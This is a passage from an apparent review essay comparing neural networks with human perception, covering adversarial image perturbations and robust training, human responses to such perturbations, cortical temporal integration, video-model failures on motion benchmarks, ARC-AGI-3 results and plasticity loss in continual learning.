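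An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a network fail. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues describe the standard procedure in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). It starts with a trained network and an image that the network labels correctly. Making one pixel slightly redder slightly changes the probability the network assigns to each label. A program calculates which way to change every pixel value to make the correct label less probable, or a chosen wrong label more probable, then takes a small step that way and repeats. A limit, ε, caps how far any value can move from its original. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

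Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a unit sums the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each multiplied by a weight of 1 or -1. If every value changes by ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about √3,072 × ε, or 55ε. If every change has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels and the total moves by 3,072ε.

Real networks are more complicated, but they show the same contrast. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations against ten networks and tried them on two others. The perturbations succeeded 57 to 89% of the time. When they were turned upside down before being added to the picture, they changed fewer than 1.5% of the two networks' answers, although their size was the same.

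Blur and noise tests measure a network's average accuracy over a type of change. Robust accuracy measures the worst case, as the share of test pictures that the network names correctly under every change within a set limit. Researchers can't check every change, because even counting only whole brightness levels, a CIFAR-10 picture can have up to 17^3,072 versions within 8 levels of the original. They therefore run the strongest attacks they have, often a standard set of four called AutoAttack, and count the pictures that the network still names correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these failed.

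Hasson and colleagues' account of direct fit concerns natural inputs, and adversarial perturbations hardly ever occur unless someone computes them. Adversarial failures are therefore weak evidence against the idea that dense sampling explains ordinary perception. They are better evidence about whether networks match the brain, because people can usually ignore the same changes.

The main defence is adversarial training, which looks for the weights θ that give

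$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here x is a picture, y its label, δ the perturbation and L the loss, a measure of the network's error. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the pictures the attack produces. In practice the attack takes about ten steps on each picture, so training needs several times as much computation. Adversarial training can be seen as dense sampling on a tiny scale, since it adds examples very close to each training picture, at the points where the network currently does worst.

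### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

Bubeck and Sellke's law gives a reason to expect larger networks to resist small perturbations better, at least if training makes use of the extra parameters. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much size and data help. They adversarially trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. The pictures came from image generators set to seven levels of quality. They then fitted the loss with

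$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite, and it was lower for better pictures. B also depends on picture quality.

The researchers used the fitted law to decide how to divide a given amount of computing between a larger network and more pictures. The previous record-holding networks were too large for their data. With the same computing budget, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point above an earlier one with 267 million. The researchers' largest run used 500 million training samples and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

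Going much further this way looks impractical. The law predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% even with perfect artificial pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind then available. That is nearly a billion times what their largest run used, so both the compute estimate and the predicted 90% limit are very long extrapolations.

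To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team classified the 2,629 perturbed pictures that their best network had misclassified. On average they got about 64% right, roughly a quarter less than on the unaltered versions. If people named all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, human accuracy over the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, most of the human judges gave the same wrong label as the network.

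The agreement between the two figures suggests, but does not establish, that networks and people share a limit. The judges were three researchers who knew the project, and nobody tested them on the 7,371 pictures. The attack also targeted the network, so 90.46% is not a worst case for people. Attacking a more robust network would produce different perturbations, which might raise or lower the share of invalid pictures. The invalid pictures show that a perfect score on this test may be impossible for any observer, but they do not account for most of the network's shortfall. Without them, the network scored 79.49% and the average person 96.46%.

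### Models trained on up to 22 billion pictures

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They tested the models on ImageNet pictures with alterations such as random colour changes, overlaid geometric patterns and pasted-in objects, and on existing sets of distorted pictures and artistic renditions. They measured the attack success rate, the share of pictures a model names correctly before the change but incorrectly after it. For the renditions, which have no unaltered originals, they estimated this rate from the drop in accuracy.

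The success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training pictures and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But larger models tend to have larger training sets, and fitting both factors together reduced the estimates to 0.46 points for data and 12.5 for model size. The difference between the smallest and largest training sets corresponds to a drop of about 13 points when data is fitted alone and about 2 points when both factors are fitted together.

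The selection of training pictures also seems to have mattered. DINOv2-G, which learned without labels from 142 million carefully selected pictures, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models had slightly higher rates, despite training on about 155 times as many pictures from the web. Because the survey compared finished models, it cannot isolate the effect of selection.

These changes were ordinary distortions, not adversarial perturbations in the sense used here, despite the study's title. Zimmerli and colleagues did not compute them against a particular network, and they leave attacks of that kind to future work. Their comparison with humans therefore also concerns ordinary distortions. Six people named over 93% of masked pictures correctly at every strength, while the best of five models named about 87% correctly at the strongest setting.

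Web-scale training does not by itself remove the vulnerability to computed perturbations. Salvatore and colleagues studied which images a network accepts as, say, a cat. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident, then repeated this many times and measured how varied the accepted images were:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

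Each λ is the variation along one independent direction. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d is k. Photographs of one CIFAR-10 category had a d of about 10, while the images an ordinary network accepted had a d of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. CLIP did little better, despite being trained on web-scale data. For "a photo of a cat" at the same resolution, d was 2,650, even though the researchers required a much closer match between image and text than real photographs reach. At full resolution, a meaningless string of letters gave about as high a d as a real description.

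Salvatore and colleagues argue that when a network accepts so many images as cats, any picture of a dog will be close to one of them. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where d was lower, though even in the most robust networks d was far higher than for photographs. The comparison with people is less secure. The low value was measured on photographs, but people would accept other images too, since they still see a cat after a slight change to any pixel. The search also starts from noise and stops once the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the accepted images keep nearly all the variety of the noise, so a high d may partly reflect how easily the network is fooled.

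An attack can also work in reverse, changing a picture beyond recognition while the network keeps its answer. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made changes to CIFAR-10 pictures that were about as large as the pictures' original content. The attacked network still gave the original label every time, with almost complete confidence, while a second network was right on 48.5%. Adversarial training did not prevent this. The direct human evidence comes from only five people, but the result shows how accuracy scores can mislead, because counting correct labels on these pictures would make the attacked network seem more robust than people.

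### How far the same perturbations affect people

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed to make networks misclassify images also affect people's judgments. They gave some of their ten networks an initial layer that blurred pictures as the eye does, and allowed changes of up to 32 brightness levels, large enough to notice. Thirty-eight people viewed pictures for about 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns, and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down in some pictures.

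Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on them than on the control. In another condition, neither label was correct, such as when a picture of an aeroplane was perturbed towards "dog". People then picked the label favoured by the perturbation more often than chance. Veerabadran and colleagues report that the perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores) of 0.66. Their participant numbers exactly match those in the 2018 paper, so they are apparently describing the same experiment, not a replication.

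The 2018 perturbations were meant to leave a picture's category obvious to anyone with time to look. In a later version with pictures of cats and dogs and no time limit, people still misclassified 13.5% of perturbed pictures and 8.9% of controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may come from large perturbations hiding useful detail.

Their main experiments avoid this problem. In one, 389 people saw two nearly identical versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. The picture might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose which version looked more like a cat or, on other trials, more like a truck. With perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness levels, they chose the version perturbed towards the category in question 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. In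 another experiment, where both versions showed the category in question, the bias was 3 to 5 points.

Even changes of two levels had a detectable effect (d of about 0.2), but people's choices followed the perturbation only 52% of the time. A network that was not used to create the perturbations followed them 85.3% of the time. The experiment shows that people are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns as networks, but not that they make the same mistakes, since choosing the more cat-like omelette is very different from mistaking an omelette for a cat.

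Other experiments give conflicting results on how much people and networks have in common in their responses to these images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably anticipate a machine's labels for many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds the agreement weak and attributes much of it to educated guesses based on colour and on the labels offered. When those factors were controlled, agreement fell almost to chance. The omelette experiment is less open to this objection because both versions share nearly all their obvious features, and people chose differently from the same pair when the question changed.

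None of these experiments measures the worst case for people, because nobody can calculate how every pixel affects a brain's answer, as a program can for a network. Elsayed and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why people resist the perturbations when they have time. Feedback connections in the brain may make people more robust, or people may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that cannot be found using networks without such connections. Some evidence suggests that the choice of network matters. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a 2023 experiment found that perturbations computed against adversarially trained networks fooled people more easily than those computed against ordinary networks, and other researchers have found perturbations that alter the responses of single neurons in primates.

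### Images on which robust networks disagree

If perturbations that fool robust networks also fool people, robust networks might process images more like people do. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models and found only a weak overall correlation between adversarial robustness and similarity to human vision. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test using controversial stimuli, which are images optimised to make two models disagree.

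They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair of classifiers, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator so as to minimise

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x) - \log f_2(B\mid x)$$

This quantity is small only when the first classifier is confident that image x shows A (say, a lion) and the second is confident that it shows B (say, a race car). A generator trained on real photographs kept the images object-like, whereas earlier searches over raw pixels had often produced images that meant nothing to people. The team kept the three most controversial images for each combination of classifiers and categories, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people chose between the two labels without a time limit, and ten people judged each image.

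| Prediction of a person's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Those made to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Those made with two others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers (average) | All | 67.3% |
| Another person (average) | All | 81.3% |

The targeted classifiers were no closer to people on the images that all ten judges labelled alike. Agreement there was between 45.3% and 54.5%.

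The way the images were selected explains much of this. The two targeted classifiers give opposite answers on every image, and people can choose only between those two answers. Each choice agrees with exactly one classifier, so the two classifiers' agreement with people must average 50%, whatever people choose. The averages for the four classifiers were 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, and the mean of these is exactly 50%. The same would happen if two people took the place of the classifiers and the images were chosen because those two people disagreed about them.

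Reznik and colleagues reply that near-chance agreement was not inevitable for any one classifier. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier reached 85.5 to 87.9% agreement. They are right, but the other three would then have averaged about 38%. The result shows that none of the four is clearly closer to people than the others. It does not estimate how often any of them would agree with people on images chosen in some other way.

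The 17 further classifiers provide better evidence of a general gap. They were not used to make the images, so their agreement with people was not forced towards 50%, yet each agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another. The classifiers also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because the images are ones on which similar classifiers are known to disagree, and nobody searched for images on which people disagree. The 14-point gap therefore applies to these images and would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

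Adversarial training gives little reason to expect networks to agree with people on such images. It keeps a network's answers stable only within a small distance of the training pictures, here 4 brightness levels out of 255, and the generated images are much further away than that. Among the 17 classifiers, neither size nor accuracy (with or without an attack) was significantly related to agreement with people, though a sample this small could reveal only a fairly strong relation.

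These results provide less evidence about rich data. The four targeted classifiers were adversarially trained on ImageNet, which is far smaller than web-scale datasets, and the comparison includes no ordinary web-trained network such as CLIP. More varied training data improved robustness to natural shifts more than architecture did, and it might also bring a network's answers on these images closer to people's. The 10,080 human judgements that Reznik and colleagues collected could be used to test this directly.

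## Structure that unfolds in time

Most of the evidence so far comes from still pictures, but the forecast by Hasson and colleagues also covers structure spread over time. Handling such structure takes several abilities. One is tolerating a change of speed within a signal, as a listener does when following an unusually fast talker. Another is integrating information over a long span, as a reader does when connecting an arrest in the last chapter with a remark in the first. A third is continuing to learn after the world has changed, as people do when they move abroad and get used to the money and manners there. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. The recurrent network in the sine-wave simulation, for example, could continue a wave but failed at unfamiliar speeds.

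### Integration windows in the cortex

Hasson was studying how the brain handles time long before 2020. In *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), he and other researchers scanned people watching silent films that ran forwards, backwards, or in shuffled pieces. An area that reacts only to what is currently on the screen should respond just as reliably to a shuffled film as to an intact one, and early visual areas did. Several higher areas responded reliably only when the film ran forwards. The researchers estimate that some of these areas depend on information from about the last 12 seconds, and others on about the last 36. They call this span the area's temporal receptive window.

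Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011), in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, did something similar with a seven-minute spoken story. They shuffled its words (about 0.7 seconds each), its sentences (about 8 seconds) or its paragraphs (about 38 seconds). Early auditory areas responded reliably to every version. Some parietal and frontal areas, at the top of the hierarchy, responded reliably only when whole paragraphs were intact. Both experiments found windows of tens of seconds. A seven-minute story could not have revealed an hour-long window, but connecting events days apart presumably also relies on stored memories.

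In *Temporal scaling of neural responses to compressed and dilated natural speech* (2014), the same group, Lerner, Honey and colleagues, played the story at five speeds without altering the pitch and scanned 15 people at each speed. Another 20 people lay in a mock scanner with recorded scanner noise and repeated the story sentence by sentence.

| Length of the story | Words repeated correctly | Sentences understood |
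|---|---|---|
| 50% (double speed) | 62% | 65% |
| 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 100% | 89% | 94% |
| 150% | 87% | 92% |
| 200% (half speed) | 87% | 91% |

The researchers stretched or squeezed each brain response to the length of the original story and compared it with the response to the story at normal speed. When the story lasted 75%, 150% or 200% of its original length, the rescaled responses matched the normal ones about as well as different people's normal responses matched each other, even in areas with long windows. At double speed, the match was significantly weaker across most areas, and comprehension also dropped. In a simulation, fMRI could detect rescaling at double speed, even though the blood flow it measures changes slowly.

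The comprehension figures are approximate. One group of ten heard the 50%, 100% and 150% versions, and another ten heard the 75% and 200% versions, so the 94% and 87% scores come from different people. These listeners also had a pause after each sentence to repeat it. People in the real scanner heard the story without these pauses, so they may have understood less than 65% of it at double speed.

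Lerner and colleagues conclude that the cortex integrates over a set amount of information, not a set length of time. *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within constrained temporal windows* reports that auditory neurons integrate sound over roughly 15 to 150 milliseconds, regardless of the surrounding sounds or how fast information arrives, which seems to contradict that conclusion. But a neuron with a fixed window of 50 milliseconds will also respond faster to faster speech. For this reason, Lerner and colleagues accept that faster responses in early auditory areas are unsurprising, and they base their conclusion on higher areas. Even there the evidence is indirect, because they measured how the response changed with speed, not how the window changed. Shuffling the story at several speeds would measure the window directly.

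### Speech at the limits of comprehension

The speed at which comprehension fails depends on the recording. In Gransier and colleagues' experiment, people understood nearly every word of slow, clear sentences shortened to 40% of their length. Lerner and colleagues' listeners had trouble at 50%, but their storyteller spoke quickly and there was scanner noise. Words per minute is a better measure. According to *A Temporal Bottleneck in the Language Comprehension Network*, people can follow about 400 words a minute, compared with about 150 in normal speech. In that paper's experiment, speech at 40% of its natural length (375 words a minute if the original pace was normal) was challenging, and speech at 20% was unintelligible.

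*Phase Alignment of Low-Frequency Neural Activity to the Amplitude Envelope of Speech* describes earlier findings that speech gets harder to understand when it is compressed so much that its rhythm exceeds about 8 beats per second. Inserting short silences brings the rhythm back below 8 and makes the speech easier to understand, even though the sounds between the silences are just as compressed as before. Many researchers explain this by slow brain rhythms that have to keep pace with syllables, but the paper suggests that the cells that respond to the start of each syllable may simply need time to recover.

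In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2023) tested several speech-recognition networks on classic distortions, such as reversing or shuffling short stretches of sound. The networks reproduced some of the human results, including tolerance of distortions they had not trained on. But inserting silences into compressed speech, which helps people understand it, did not help any of the networks.

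The silences may help people because the brain needs time to recover between syllables. A network's units don't, so for a network the silences only make the speech less like its training recordings. If so, the networks' failure is good evidence that they process speech differently from people, but weaker evidence that people are more robust in daily life, where fast talkers don't insert regular silences. The networks are also several years old. In the experiments with distorted pictures, training on a distortion usually removed the difficulty, and the same would probably happen with chopped-up speech.

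People also need less preparation for a change of speed. Listeners in the *Phase Alignment* study adapted immediately to speech slowed to a third of its normal pace, a pace that is rare outside certain illnesses. But the recogniser Kawamura and Rekimoto tested got worse as soon as speech was slower than normal. Practice helps people further. In *Perceptual Learning of Time-Compressed Speech* (Banai and Lavner, 2012), non-native speakers of Hebrew who had five practice sessions with compressed speech improved significantly more over about two weeks than others who only took the tests at the beginning and end.

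### Videos in which every frame is noise

A video can hide its content so well that no single frame reveals anything. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, made 451 such videos, which contain words, objects or moving scenes. To show a word, a program starts with two fields of random black and white dots, $N_{1}$ and $N_{2}$, and fills each frame with

$$F_t(x,y)=\begin{cases}N_{1}(x,\;y+vt \bmod h) & \text{inside the letters}\\ N_{2}(x,\;y-vt \bmod h) & \text{outside them}\end{cases}$$

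where t is time, v is speed and h is the height of the picture. The dots inside the letters therefore move one way and the dots outside move the other way. People see the word at once, because they group things that move together. If they pause the video, the word disappears.

Six people named 98% of the contents correctly on average. More than 25 video-language models, which take in video and answer in text, named none. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the largest with a publicly known size had 78 billion parameters.

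The number of frames is an obvious suspect, because models often receive only about one frame per second. Upadhyay and colleagues tested three people on 120 of the videos at different frame rates:

| Frames per second | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 12.8% | 59.4% | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Four models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This rules out frame rate as the whole explanation for the four models, GPT-4o and three small Qwen models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At one frame per second, people would have scored zero too.

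Upadhyay and colleagues think the cause is architectural. They trained two of the models on 400 of the videos, and both still scored 0%. They also used an ordinary computer-vision program to find the boundaries between areas moving in opposite directions, and drew these boundaries onto the frames. GPT-4o's score then rose to 59.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B's to 51.5%, although both stayed below 4% on moving scenes. The models could therefore recognise many of the shapes once another program had detected the motion.

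The drawn boundaries show which step was missing, but not that the architecture prevents a model from learning it. Direct fit requires dense sampling, and 400 videos are very few for a network that has to learn to detect a new kind of motion. Stronger evidence for an architectural limit is that two video-classification networks could not even learn to tell whether a clip contained a hidden shape. Their training loss stayed around 0.7, close to the 0.693 they would get by giving both answers equal probability. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute this to architectures that work on individual frames, but one of the two networks, V-JEPA 2, was built and trained for video. The failure may therefore come from what these networks learned to represent, or from how the team trained them, rather than from an inability to compare frames.

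A suitable inductive bias seems to help. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment by Tangemann and colleagues in which a model of motion-sensitive cells in the cortex did as well as people at separating a moving shape from its background of random dots. Forty deep networks for estimating motion failed. *GenMatter* (2026) describes a model that groups parts of a scene by their motion. The researchers made 140 short videos of objects rotating in front of a background with the same texture, and had people and the model judge whether two marked points belonged to the same object. In an example with fast rotation, the model correctly placed the points on different objects 86% of the time, compared with 90% for people. These results show that machines can see this kind of motion, but neither model is a general-purpose system, so they don't show that one network can do this along with everything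 else.

### Timing in ordinary videos

Videos of moving noise are rare outside laboratories, and a model could fail on them but still follow ordinary events well. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 pairs of videos, most of them under 15 seconds. The videos in a pair show the same things and differ only in timing. For example, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. Each pair comes with two questions whose answers differ between the videos, so a model that ignores timing can answer both questions correctly for both videos only by luck.

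| | All four answers correct | Single answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 6.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) | 19.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL (235 billion) | 25.8% | 66.9% |
| Molmo2 (8 billion) | 31.2% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5 | 46.3% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 76.2% |
| People | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Size made only a small difference. The larger Qwen3-VL has about 29 times as many parameters as the smaller one and scored six points higher, but Molmo2, with 8 billion parameters, beat both. The best models did worse on questions about how something happened, such as how fast or how forcefully, than on questions about what happened. GPT-5's score fell from 58.3% on the "what" questions to 32.4% on the "how" questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 49.5% to 37.3%.

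Li and colleagues gave the models one frame per second, which may well be too few to show the difference between shaking a cup and holding it. They report that extra frames and more reasoning time helped little, with GPT-5 gaining only 3.3 points. The human score may also be higher than it would be on a random sample of videos, because Li and colleagues kept a pair only if two reviewers agreed on everything about it, including the answers. Neither point comes close to explaining a difference of 50 points. Both leading models have since had successors, so the gap may be different in late 2026.

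More recent tests show uneven progress. *CogArena* (2026) tested models on psychology experiments, including one in which the viewer judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting while some dots move at random. Gemini 3 Flash did better than chance in 9 of 10 sessions, while Kimi, Qwen and GPT-5.4 nano did so in none. The test's floor condition also passed in 2 of 10 sessions, so one pass is weak evidence, but nine are hard to explain by luck. Gemini beat chance on weakly coordinated motion in only 5 sessions, and its accuracy rose with the share of coordinated dots, as people's does, in only 4. At least one general-purpose model can therefore detect some motion that no single frame contains, though not reliably. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3 Flash are among the smaller models in their families, so the test doesn't show how well the largest ones would do.

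Models also have trouble combining separate glimpses. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) replaced each frame of a video with several copies that each showed different parts of it. People combined the fragments and recognised the action, but the models often did not. The models also struggled to name basic camera movements, such as panning and zooming. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), every model had difficulty finding frames by their timing, and more than half scored below chance on that task. People scored above chance on all the benchmark's tasks, though they too did poorly on at least one.

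### Hours, days and years

Hasson and colleagues considered GPT-2 no match for people at integrating information from several senses over hours, days and years. GPT-2 could take in 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, which is roughly 770 words, or five minutes of speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, accepts about a million tokens, or more than 80 hours of transcribed speech, so the capacity to take in hours of material is no longer a limit for text.

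Video takes up far more room, and a model may not use all the information it has available. The software developer Simon Willison describes TimeScope, a test that inserts clips of 5 to 10 seconds into videos lasting from one minute to eight hours. Models must find the clips, combine what several of them show, or analyse the movement in them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to 100% on videos of up to 20 minutes but lower on longer ones.

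Finding a short clip in a long video also requires less integration than the video's length suggests, because the answer depends on a few seconds and the rest is a distraction. Noticing that a friend has become more withdrawn over a year requires combining evidence from many meetings, since no single one is enough. A good test of long integration would ask questions whose answers depend on many small pieces of information spread over the whole recording, such as whether a worker's technique improved during a shift.

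The time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, may look like evidence about how well models handle structure that unfolds in time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) includes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic cites a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

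These hours measure how much work a task involves for a person, not how long a model has to combine information over. A programmer may spend a day writing 20 functions, each of which depends on little more than the one before. A model can finish much faster, and it can save its progress in files and reread them when needed. Conversely, recognising an old schoolmate takes a second but depends on information from decades ago. Longer horizons show that models can keep a long series of actions on course, which GPT-2 could not do, but they provide little evidence about whether models can combine sights and sounds over days.

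To retain information over days or years, most language models depend on external memory. Their weights stay fixed between conversations, so software has to save notes from earlier ones and add the relevant notes to the next input. This can work well for facts, such as a user's name or the state of a project, but less well for things that nobody thought to write down. In people, experience also changes how later things look and sound, as five sessions of practice did for Banai and Lavner's listeners. A note that a speaker talks fast does not have that effect. The remark by Hasson and colleagues is therefore out of date for hours of text, only partly out of date for hours of video, and still largely right about years of experience through several senses.

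### Unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can learn while acting. Each environment is a small grid game without instructions. The system has to try actions, watch what changes, work out the goal and then reach it. A model's weights normally stay the same during the test, so it can use what it has discovered only if its input still contains a record of its earlier steps.

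The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people can solve all of the environments. The best model at the time of release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to the foundation's report on that model. The foundation's September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on the standard harness. A harness is the software that shows the environment to a model, passes on its actions and manages its record of earlier steps. The foundation uses the standard one to compare models from different companies.

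Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. A model's results can therefore depend greatly on how software handles its history, which is a form of memory, so the higher score does not mean that the model improved. People bring their own memory to the test, so in one sense the higher score is a fair measure of the whole system. But comparing it with another model's score on the standard harness would confuse differences between models with differences between harnesses.

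The scores also measure efficiency, because they compare the number of actions a solver takes with the number people took. A score of 62.7% therefore does not mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the environments. Even a perfect score would show a model's ability only on small games with simple graphics.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months is hard to reconcile with the view that networks with fixed weights can't adapt to unfamiliar rules. Whether it supports direct fit is less clear. The foundation does not publish the test environments, but developers knew what kind of game to expect and could train their models on similar ones. If they did so extensively, the test games may have fallen within the models' interpolation zone, as Hasson and colleagues would predict. If they did not, the models learned a method of exploring that carries over to new rules. The scores alone are not enough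 to determine which happened.

### Training that never ends

Another way to cope with a changing world is to keep adjusting the weights. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that ordinary training gradually stops working when it continues like this. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, keeping its weights from one task to the next. Each task was to tell two ImageNet classes apart. In an earlier version of the paper, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model.

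The network had become worse at learning, which differs from the better-known problem of forgetting old tasks. The researchers ruled out forgetting by always testing the network on the task it had just trained on. One cause is that some ReLU units come to receive a negative total for every input. Such a unit always outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't change that, so training cannot revive it. Weights can also grow so large that each adjustment has little effect.

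Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing the weights of a small fraction of little-used units with new random ones. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn. The researchers conclude that gradient descent needs a random component to sustain learning.

That conclusion is probably too strong. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) traced the loss to several separate mechanisms. They found that combining two common techniques preserved plasticity well in many experiments: layer normalisation, which keeps the signals in each layer within a steady range, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Neither technique replaces units at random. The experiments included simple artificial tasks and Atari games but did not cover every situation, so a random component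 may still help in some cases.

The test also differs from most changes in the world, because successive pairs of ImageNet categories have little to do with one another, while a person who changes jobs or countries can still use most of what they knew before. Developers can also avoid the problem by training a new network from scratch on old and new data together, but this is expensive and does not let a network learn day by day. For Hasson and colleagues' forecast, the results imply that a rich stream of data is not enough if the network cannot keep learning from it, but they do not show that networks will never be able to.

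### Delays, rhythms and regulation

Some researchers suspect that networks handle time badly because their units have no timing of their own. Habashy, Evans and colleagues point out in *Adapting to time* (2024) that nerve cells' signal speeds vary more than tenfold, and the rates at which their responses fade vary almost a hundredfold. Units in an artificial network usually differ only in their weights and biases.

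Habashy and colleagues built small spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses as nerve cells do. Each network had two input units, four to six hidden units and one output unit. A unit fires when its total input exceeds 1.1 millivolts. Suppose two pulses of 1 millivolt each leave their sources 3 milliseconds apart. If the first has faded by the time the second arrives, the total never reaches 1.1 millivolts. If the first connection is 3 milliseconds slower, the pulses arrive together and add up to 2 millivolts, so the unit fires in response to that timing pattern. Barn owls use delays in a similar way to locate sounds.

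The networks had to solve logic problems whose inputs were short trains of pulses. In each run, an evolutionary program tried about two million variants over 20 generations, breeding new ones from the best. Networks that could change only their weights failed on some of the problems. Networks that could adapt their delays solved the problems where the answer was a number of pulses, even with all weights fixed at the same value. Networks that could adapt both their weights and their timing also withstood noise better.

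Weights and fading rates together also solved those problems by imitating delays, which weakens the case for delays themselves. Habashy and colleagues accept that solutions with weights alone may exist but be harder to find. A larger network with many units or with recurrent connections has other ways to store earlier input, so delays may matter most when units are scarce, as in a small animal or a low-power chip, and perhaps less in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Results from networks with six hidden units don't show whether delays would help with SpookyBench, the videos of moving noise made by Upadhyay and colleagues.

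Rhythms could help networks handle changes of speed. *Learning Long Temporal Sequences in Spiking Networks by Multiplexing Neural Oscillations* describes a recurrent spiking network that was fed several regular rhythms at once and trained to produce the sound of a spoken word. The aim was for the network to say the word faster or slower without further training, as a person can. This directly addresses the kind of failure that Hasson and colleagues' recurrent network showed, but producing a word the network has already learned is easier than understanding an unfamiliar speaker.

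Other proposals copy the processes that keep the brain's activity stable. In *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks*, Hakim (2026) adds four kinds of regulation to a network, modelled on brain processes that take about 5 milliseconds, 2 seconds, 5 minutes, and an hour or more. The fastest reduces the output of overactive units by 5% when at least two of four warning signs appear. The slowest multiplies all the weights by 0.999 when performance falls or the weights grow too large. Hakim reports that networks with all four kinds were more accurate and recovered better from disturbances than networks with regulation on a single timescale.

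In the tests, the network classifies molecules, graphs and pictures, none of which unfold over minutes or hours. The results may show that the added regulation stabilises training, but they cannot show that the four timescales matter because of structure in the data. Shrinking the weights slightly is also close to weight decay, which Lyle and colleagues had already found useful. A more informative test would train the network on a stream that changes at several speeds, such as street sound recorded over many days, and compare it with a network that has only layer normalisation and weight decay.

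## Networks trained on the experience of children and animals

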